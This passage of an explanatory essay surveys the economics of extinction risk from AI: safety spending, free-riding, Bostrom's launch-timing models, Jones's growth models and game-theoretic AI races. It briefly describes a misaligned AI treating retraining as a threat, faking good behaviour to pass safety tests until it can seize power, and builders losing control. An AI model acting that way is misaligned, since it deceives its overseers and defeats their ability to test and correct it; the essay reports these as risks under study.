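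Longtermists would want to go further. They might pay for self-sufficient refuges whose residents could rebuild civilisation, or slow down any technology with even a tiny chance of causing extinction. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject many such measures because they would be very expensive and save few people now alive. But Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermist policy would be only slightly safer than policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because the most promising precautions already pass a cost-benefit test and each new one has less risk left to remove. If Americans were also willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, they would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

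### Would the money buy any safety?

Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented his work, doubts both the danger and the remedy. He argues that people are not slowing AI down because it is too valuable to them. A superintelligent AI would therefore have little reason to fear that people would destroy it, or to kill them first. It would be in danger only if it stopped being useful. Gans thinks malicious people using AI deserve more attention, because AI will be powerful enough for them to cause harm with it before it can judge whether humans are a threat.

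This argument addresses only one reason an AI might kill people. An AI could also kill them without feeling threatened, for example by building factories that boiled the oceans. People who value AI in general can still replace a particular system, as companies do whenever they release a better model. A misaligned system that wanted to keep its goals could also see retraining as a threat, even if the people retraining it were making a fortune from it.

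Gans's point about the remedy is stronger. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he does not expect to happen. If he is right, the main sacrifice for safety would be waiting longer for medicines, products and profits. Jones's figures for research budgets would then be of little use in judging whether the delay was worthwhile, especially for someone who hoped AI would help them live longer.

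The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who holds it and wants to save as many lives as possible might also find a better use for their money than preventing extinction. Bed nets that protect children from malaria can save a life for roughly $4,500. If Shulman and Thornley's precautions lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 per life. If they lowered it by 0.5 points, the cost would be $16,000 per life.

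AI safety could still save lives more cheaply than bed nets if each dollar spent on it did more than a dollar spent on the whole set. If $10 billion cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, it would save a life for about $1,250. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that the world's population is getting older, so preventing a later extinction would save fewer years of life per person. It also points out that a lot depends on how much risk an extra dollar removes. The first billion dollars would probably achieve more than the hundredth, so AI safety might be the better choice at first and bed nets later.

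For a selfish donor, AI safety competes with a better car, a smoke alarm or a visit to the doctor, not with bed nets in another country, which don't protect the donor. If spending $1,000 on such personal protection lowers the donor's own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, it is worth exactly what it costs. A $1,000 gift to AI safety would have to benefit the donor at least as much.

### Why a $1,000 gift may be worth one cent to the giver

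Suppose a $1,000 gift to AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, an invented figure. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth one cent to each American, including the giver, and about $3.3 million to all 330 million of them. The country as a whole gains far more than $1,000 from a gift that leaves the giver $999.99 worse off.

Protection from extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. A selfish person will therefore want to keep their own money and let others pay, which economists call free-riding. If everyone does this, nobody pays, and everyone is worse off than if they had all paid.

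A tax could solve the problem. Suppose every American paid $300, and the resulting $99 billion lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each person would get a benefit worth $10,000. But someone who donated $300 when nobody else did would get almost nothing for it. A selfish person could therefore sensibly refuse to donate and still vote for the tax.

Self-interest also gives people little reason to campaign for such a tax. One vote rarely decides an election, and months of campaigning would take a lot of someone's time while barely improving their own safety. Shulman and Thornley write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", even though many people would benefit from one. Politicians also have little reason to take the lead if most voters don't know about the danger. Shulman and Thornley expect people who are willing to make sacrifices for others, including longtermists,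 to do much of the work. Appeals to self-interest may persuade the public to accept a safety policy, but campaigning for one probably still requires altruists.

### Countries can free-ride too

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones's model does not specify who would pay. National governments are the obvious candidates, but a country that prevented extinction by AI would also protect every other country, including those that had paid nothing. The pandemic was different because people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first.

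Asteroids are a better comparison than Covid-19 because a large one could also kill everyone, and deflecting it would also protect everyone. In 2022, NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that US efforts of this kind cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at around $0.75 million each. The government could have spent ten times as much before reaching the $7.5 million per life that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

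Spending is low despite public support for asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults considered it a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge how much to spend on very unlikely disasters. This would be even harder for AI, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path but experts can only guess at the chance of an AI takeover. Or perhaps people think extinction is less bad than all the individual deaths combined. A purely selfish person would not think so, since only their own death counts to them.

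Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing, as we would expect if they were free-riding. By Shulman and Thornley's calculation, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States but only about $10 billion to an equally rich country with 5 million people. If that cut cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

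Chevalier also worries that if one country restricted AI, others might speed up to take the profits. The first country's citizens could then give up the benefits of AI without becoming any safer.

### The few people whose decisions matter

Self-interest is a stronger motive for people who can noticeably change the risk. The risk reductions in this table are invented, and each life is valued at $10 million.

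| Person and action | Cut in extinction risk | Worth to that person | Worth to 330 million Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor gives $1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 cent | $3.3 million |
| A researcher works on safety for a year | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $330 million |
| The head of an AI company delays a dangerous model | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |

The researcher would be foolish to change careers for one dollar's worth of extra safety, but might do it if the work was also interesting and well paid. The head of the company would benefit enough personally to affect an ordinary decision. A president who could impose the same delay on every company would have at least as much reason to act. Appeals to self-interest are therefore much better aimed at a few hundred people in governments and AI companies than at millions of possible donors.

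Even $10,000 is very little compared with what a company might lose by waiting. Suppose its founder would gain $5 billion by releasing a new system early, and the release would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the founder's own added risk of death counts as a loss of only $100,000. By the same measure, the total loss to Americans is $33 trillion. A purely selfish founder would refuse only if they valued their own life at more than $500 billion.

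An extra $5 billion would hardly change the life of a founder who already has $10 billion, and many people in that position would probably turn it down if it came with a 1% chance of dying. The money would matter far more to employees who hold shares in the company but are not yet rich. Founders may also want fame, influence or a place in history, and there is no obvious limit to how much of these a person can enjoy.

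The people who make these decisions may also be unusually willing to take risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide for everyone, and that their careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". This impression is unmeasured but plausible, because cautious people are less likely to found such companies. A founder who thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway has even less to gain from waiting.

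Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. A factory that poisons a river makes its neighbours bear part of the cost of its products. Governments can correct this by making the factory pay for the damage, so its owners take more care. Jones (2026) argues that AI companies likewise do not bear the risks they create for everyone else.

Making a company pay afterwards cannot work for extinction, because no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. It would hardly work for a smaller catastrophe either. If AI killed 10 million Americans, damages of $10 million per death would total $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. A company that can lose no more than it owns has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

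Liability can still make companies more careful about accidents they would survive, and this would help if the same precautions also prevented larger disasters. For extinction, governments would have to charge companies in advance. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI systems run on and using the money for safety research. This would fund research that no selfish donor would pay for. But a tax on chips alone would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one with the same number of chips, so it would give neither a reason to take more care.

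## Could a self-interested person rationally want to rush?

The case for safety so far leaves out the fact that everyone alive today will die even without AI, most of them within a few decades. If successful AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a selfish person might expect to live longer by accepting a serious risk now than by avoiding it. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that the danger is imaginary, because someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still want to hurry.

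### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sets out this view in detail. Bostrom, a philosopher well known for warning that AI could cause extinction, still thinks it could. But he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery, but will probably die within months without it, and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy.

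Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. A better surgeon might be available next year, but the patient might not live that long. Similarly, delaying superintelligence to do more safety research could make it less dangerous, but some people would die during the delay.

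Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts everyone alive but nobody born later. Although this view differs from selfishness, the two give the same answer for a person of average age and health, because both depend on whether AI would lengthen that person's life on average. He leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and trade between superintelligences, though some of these could affect whether a takeover would kill people at all.

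### When does launching beat never launching?

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, *L*<sub>1</sub> the number they can expect if the launch succeeds, and *p* the chance that the launch kills them immediately. Never launching gives them *L*<sub>0</sub> years. Launching gives them *L*<sub>1</sub> years with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise none. Launching therefore gives a longer life on average if (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *L*<sub>0</sub>, which means:

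*p* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live an average of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

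The limit also depends on a person's age. This table applies the rule to people with different numbers of years left.

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if it adds 20 years | Limit if it gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |

The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, because the limit for the average person would still be 90% if superintelligence gave people 400 years. It matters more whether superintelligence would extend life by centuries or by decades, and nobody knows which. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But people would live that long only if medicine stopped ageing altogether and civilisation stayed safe for over a thousand years.

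A self-interested person could also accept more risk if life after the launch were better. If it were twice as good, someone with 40 years left who stood to gain 20 more could accept a risk of up to 67%, instead of 33%.

The rule concerns the chance of death, which may be lower than the chance of a takeover. Suppose, as Greenblatt guesses, that a takeover would kill half of all people, and that the rest would live out their remaining 40 years. Someone who stood to gain 20 years from success could then accept a takeover risk of up to 50%. But the rule ignores fates worse than death, which could lower the limit a lot.

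### How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

People can delay a launch to make it safer, instead of choosing between launching now and never launching. Suppose launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year would lower the risk to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But a person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life. That loss is 2.5% × 80%, or 2 points. At a 20% risk, launching now and waiting a year are therefore about equally good for that person.

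More generally, let *m* be the person's yearly chance of dying from other causes and *g* the fraction of the AI risk that safety work removes each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if *p* × *g* is greater than *m* × (1 − *p*). So it makes sense to wait until the risk has fallen to about:

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *g*)

Bostrom's full formula treats time as continuous and counts the years people live before the launch. For this example, it gives a break-even risk of about 19%.

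An early launch can be best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because many people would die before the risk fell very far. That last result depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones, which few people do.

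This table shows how the best waiting time changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds assumptions one by one. In every row, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
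| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year is also worth less than the one before | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters more than these waiting times suggest. With a 3% discount rate, the 97% limit for launching rather than never launching falls to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. In the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. For someone that impatient, the limit would be only about 8%, or 54% if superintelligence also made life twice as good straight away. Bostrom notes that if the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry, because waiting also delays the better life.

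Extra years may also lose value as a person gets more of them. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a curve based on research in health economics, in which a lifespan twice as long is only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would need at least a 60% chance of success to risk immediate death for a doubled lifespan. To go from 40 remaining years to 60, they would accept at most a 26% risk of death, instead of 33%.

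The prospect of a very long life is a reason to dislike delay, but it also makes safety more valuable. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, each percentage-point reduction in risk adds 14 years to a person's life expectancy. If AI did not extend life at all, the same reduction would add about five months for someone with 40 years left. So a selfish person who hopes to live for centuries should be especially willing to pay for safety work that doesn't slow AI down.

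### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work may progress much faster once the dangerous system exists. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on the dangerous one. Afterwards, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

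In his main examples, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, and at 25% a year for the next year. This cuts the risk roughly in half within 16 months. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and later to 2%. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%.

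In the models, it is also better to reach that stage sooner. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, the risk is 20%, and safety progress before its arrival is 5% a year. If people could choose any date, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks changing the length of the final pause would probably matter more than a similar change in the time needed to build the system, and would be easier to do.

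Safety tests would let people adjust the length of the pause as they learn more about the risk. In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the system's remaining risk. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other cases, good results make an earlier launch worthwhile.

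This advice depends on two optimistic assumptions. One is that the danger comes almost entirely from the launch. A system capable of taking over might do so while researchers were still studying it, and rushing to build it would bring that danger forward. The other is that the system does not fake good behavior to pass its tests. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could seize power might pass every test, and the good results would lead people to launch it sooner.

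Bostrom also worries that a pause could come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more, push AI work towards less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. For these and other reasons, he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why the old and the young should want different dates

An average yearly death risk of 2.5% helps calculate what is best for a whole population, but hardly anyone faces exactly that risk. Suppose a year of safety work cuts the risk from AI from 20% to 18%. Someone in their eighties with eight years left has about a 12.5% chance of dying each year, if that chance is constant. Dying during the wait would lower their chance of living to see a good outcome by 12.5% × 80%, or 10 percentage points, while the safety work would raise it by 2. A healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.07% chance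 of dying that year, so they would lose less than 0.1 points for the same 2-point gain.

Two equally selfish people could agree about every fact and still want different launch dates for advanced AI. An older person should want to launch now, while a 20-year-old should want to wait until the risk is much lower. A seriously ill young person could have as much reason to hurry as someone in their eighties.

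Bostrom argues that poor and unhappy people should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch somewhat sooner.

However, sick people may value the life they have more than this suggests. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that life does not lose its value after 70, but it is also evidence that people in poor health may be reluctant to risk their lives for better health.

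Someone who thinks that about 70 years makes a full life would reach a different conclusion, because the old would gain much less from living longer, while the young could still lose decades they had expected to have. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that people may tire of life in old age because of illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure.

Age could strongly affect how soon selfish decision-makers want to launch AI. An 80-year-old president or investor has power and comfort to lose, but money cannot yet buy them another 50 years. They may therefore want to launch much sooner than a 30-year-old engineer at the same company.

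### Would greater wealth justify the risk?

Even if AI did nothing for health, it could make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when the extra wealth would be worth a risk of extinction. Jones's 2023 working paper of the same name supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that people can run it for as long as they like and then switch it off.

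A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year, with its 1% risk of death, therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep going. But as they get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because another year of AI would then cost as much as it gained.

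The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, as economists often assume, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as many economists think, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If it falls faster still, the total risk worth taking is about 2%. And if the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, people should not run it at all in any of these cases.

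Longer life changes this result much more than greater wealth does. In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they first use the AI, which then makes the economy grow by 10% a year forever. In the middle case, a risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking. Unlimited wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Additional wealth eventually adds very little to a person's life, but Jones points out that a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of death.

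Rich people have the least to gain from more money, so they should be the least willing to risk their lives for it. But their money cannot stop them from ageing, so the hope of a longer life could still persuade them to take the risk, which would weaken appeals to their self-interest.

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones, a fellow there, shares Growiec and Prettner's concern that AI entrepreneurs may be unusually willing to take risks. He also expects poor people and poor countries to be more willing to gamble, because extra income would improve their lives more.

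Jones's first model assumes that the economy does not grow without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one of the most risk-tolerant cases, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also finds that people should sometimes pause AI to make it safer, depending on how quickly research reduces the risk and how much they value the future.

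### Why selfish people might launch sooner than humanity should

A selfish person has a reason to hurry that humanity as a whole does not, because an individual can die in many ways that would leave humanity alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger of going without its protection against disasters such as war and engineered pandemics. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it.

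The formula is still *p* = *m*/(*m* + *g*), but *m* now depends on whose survival matters. Binder assumes that humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year from other causes, and that safety work removes 10% of the AI risk each year. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. A government that thinks it has a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war should launch the AI when the AI risk is about 9%. For a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from any cause, the figure is 20%.

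Binder concludes that sharing safety research could increase the chance of extinction in the short run if a selfish government or company used it as a reason to launch sooner. Suppose a launch has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and researchers publish a method that lowers this to 8%. The government in the example would have kept waiting at 15%, but at 8% its self-interest favors launching. Humanity would have been better off if the government had waited until the risk was close to 1%.

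Safety research is still useful, since the new method would cut the risk almost in half if the government was going to launch anyway. But self-interest can lead people to support safety only until the risk is low enough for them personally, and stopping then may be much too soon for everyone else.

### Is "never" the right comparison?

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with a world in which superintelligence never arrives and medicine never improves much. Few people argue for that world. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

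Ordinary medical research, or AI systems limited to medicine, might also extend life. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they would give a person the same 1,400 years. That person's life expectancy without superintelligence would rise from 40 years to 312 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400), and the limit would fall from 97% to 78%. With a 50% chance, the limit would fall to 49%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile, but he treats this as a separate case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

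A breakthrough in slowing ageing would affect the choice of launch date even more. Bostrom suggests that people might wait 50 years for AI to become very safe if they were confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%. Their risk of death over those 50 years would be no higher than it now is over less than ten. So a selfish person who wants to live for centuries has a good reason to support research on ageing, which doesn't carry a risk of extinction.

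### Children and the survival of humanity

Most people also want their families to live. A grandmother might prefer an early launch for her own sake but a later one for her grandchildren, who have more time to wait. Bostrom thinks caring about family makes little difference overall, because the grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake.

That seems plausible for relatives who are already alive, but people may also care whether humanity continues, and no similar concern favors rushing. On the person-affecting view, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. The two are also equally bad for a purely selfish person, whose chance of dying is the same in both cases. But if 10% of people die, the survivors can still have children, whereas if everyone dies, humanity ends. Jones notes that many people feel these risks are not equivalent,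 and that this could justify more caution than his models imply.

Even a modest concern for humanity can change the best launch date a lot. If the risk of extinction in the model starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%, gaining about 910 more years of life on average. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years to protect humanity could wait about 19.5 years, by which time the risk would be around 6%, two-thirds lower than at the selfish person's launch date.

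### Has anyone agreed to take the risk?

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

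This is mainly a moral objection, and a selfish person who controlled the launch could ignore it. But everyone else has a selfish reason to want a say in the decision, because the person in charge may be older, more willing to gamble, or more likely to profit from success than they are.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the models assume. He expects that most would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence. He may be right, but people might accept more risk if they were seriously ill and believed that AI could cure them.

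Häggström worries most about how people will use Bostrom's paper. Bostrom can say he is just working out the consequences of one moral view, but readers may remember only that humanity should hurry. Häggström fears that this could encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others who already want to press ahead.

Bostrom has answered critics that the 97% is only the point up to which launching would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of the simplest rule, which ignores a lot that matters, and not a level of acceptable risk. He also describes the person-affecting view as one part of a fuller moral view, not the one he would endorse after considering everything. That is a fair answer to anyone who quotes the 97% as a recommendation. The surgery comparison also rests on the person-affecting view, as the paper states in its abstract and conclusions. Unlike a failed operation,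 which kills only the patient, extinction would also rule out future generations.

### Who would get the extra years?

The calculations assume that everyone who survives the launch receives the benefits. But the owners of AI might keep most of them, and a treatment for ageing might be too expensive for many people. Someone who expects to be left out has much less reason to gamble.

Suppose a treatment developed with AI would add 20 years to the life of someone with 40 years left, but that person has only a one in ten chance of getting it. Success would then add two years to their life on average, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 33% to about 5%. If the treatment gave people 1,400 years, a one in ten chance of getting it would still justify a risk of up to 77%. So unequal access would matter most if AI brought only modest improvements in health.

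The head of an AI company could reasonably expect to be among the first to receive any treatment. People who are unsure of getting it would face the same risk of death for a smaller expected gain. Among people of the same age and health, those who control the launch may therefore have the strongest selfish reasons to hurry.

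## If all sides would lose, why do companies and states race?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Yet anyone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, including its builders, would seem to have every reason not to build it. The United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, finds this puzzling because standard investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait.

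Companies and states race partly because some people doubt the danger and some hope superintelligence will help them live longer. But even people who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence might build it if they expected a rival to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two main ways to describe this problem.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

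In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to show how supporters of racing see the situation. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
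| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race in either case. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but not otherwise. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

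| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better to hold back if B holds back (10 rather than 2) and to race if B races (1 rather than 0). Joint restraint and a race are both stable, because neither side can gain by being the only one to change.

The kind of agreement that would work depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, one side would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying, so a treaty needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, each side would comply if it were confident enough that the other would too.

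Public statements do little to show which dilemma people are in. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that several heads of AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. But both sides of a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, even though neither would do it themselves.

### How competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

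A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each then does best by choosing this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

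safety = μ/(*e* × *n*)

With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and a μ of 2, both teams take full precautions. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. This is because cutting a corner gives a team as much speed as before, but the team is now less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself. Halving the enmity between the five teams would lower the risk to 20%.

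Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. Two bitter rivals with a μ of 2 have no risk of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's capability. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. It rises to 42% if they also know each other's, because a leader with a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead.

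The model leaves out the most important choice here, whether to race at all. No team can decline, and somebody always builds the AI. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than a hated rival's victory. This excludes the main point of the shared-interest argument, that people could survive losing a race but not extinction.

### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that supporters of a race between states already hold beliefs that give them reason not to race. If superintelligence would not give its owner a decisive military advantage, there is no urgent need to get it first. If it would, a state racing to build it would face three dangers.

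A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival would have less reason to attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The builders might also lose control of the system, which by assumption could defeat any army, including their own. They would have very little time to develop ways of controlling it, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

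Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, so they face a trust dilemma. They say this follows if the chance of disaster is "non-negligible", but that condition seems too weak. A state could accept a noticeable risk of disaster if it wanted superintelligence badly enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a more exact condition. Suppose a disaster would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, compared with nobody building superintelligence. A side that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back if the risk of disaster is greater than:

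1/(1 + *k*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to leave a side with no reason to race, provided it trusts its rival to hold back. If disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back doesn't expect to lose. But how bad losing would be does affect how much trust a side needs before it risks holding back.

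A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that, for an individual leader, winning could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Bostrom's 97% limit is a special case of the same formula. A person with 40 years left who could live for 1,400 could gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so *k* is about 0.03. The post's author replies that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, but that heads of AI companies might be. If so, two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a trust dilemma.

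A state that would prefer joint restraint may still build superintelligence if it fears that a rival will. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. The United States therefore accepts the smaller risk and builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5% would reverse the decision.

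### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause would be in a country's own interest. Two countries each choose whether to race or to pause for the sake of safety. A pause is temporary, so a country that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence. The model has four main variables:

- The **capability gap** is how far one country is ahead. Equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice.
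- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser then gets 1 − *W*.
- The **cost of lost control**, *C*, measures how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with a safe win worth 1. Both countries get −*C*, whoever built it.
- **Uncertainty**, σ, concerns what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

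There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure loosely on expert surveys.

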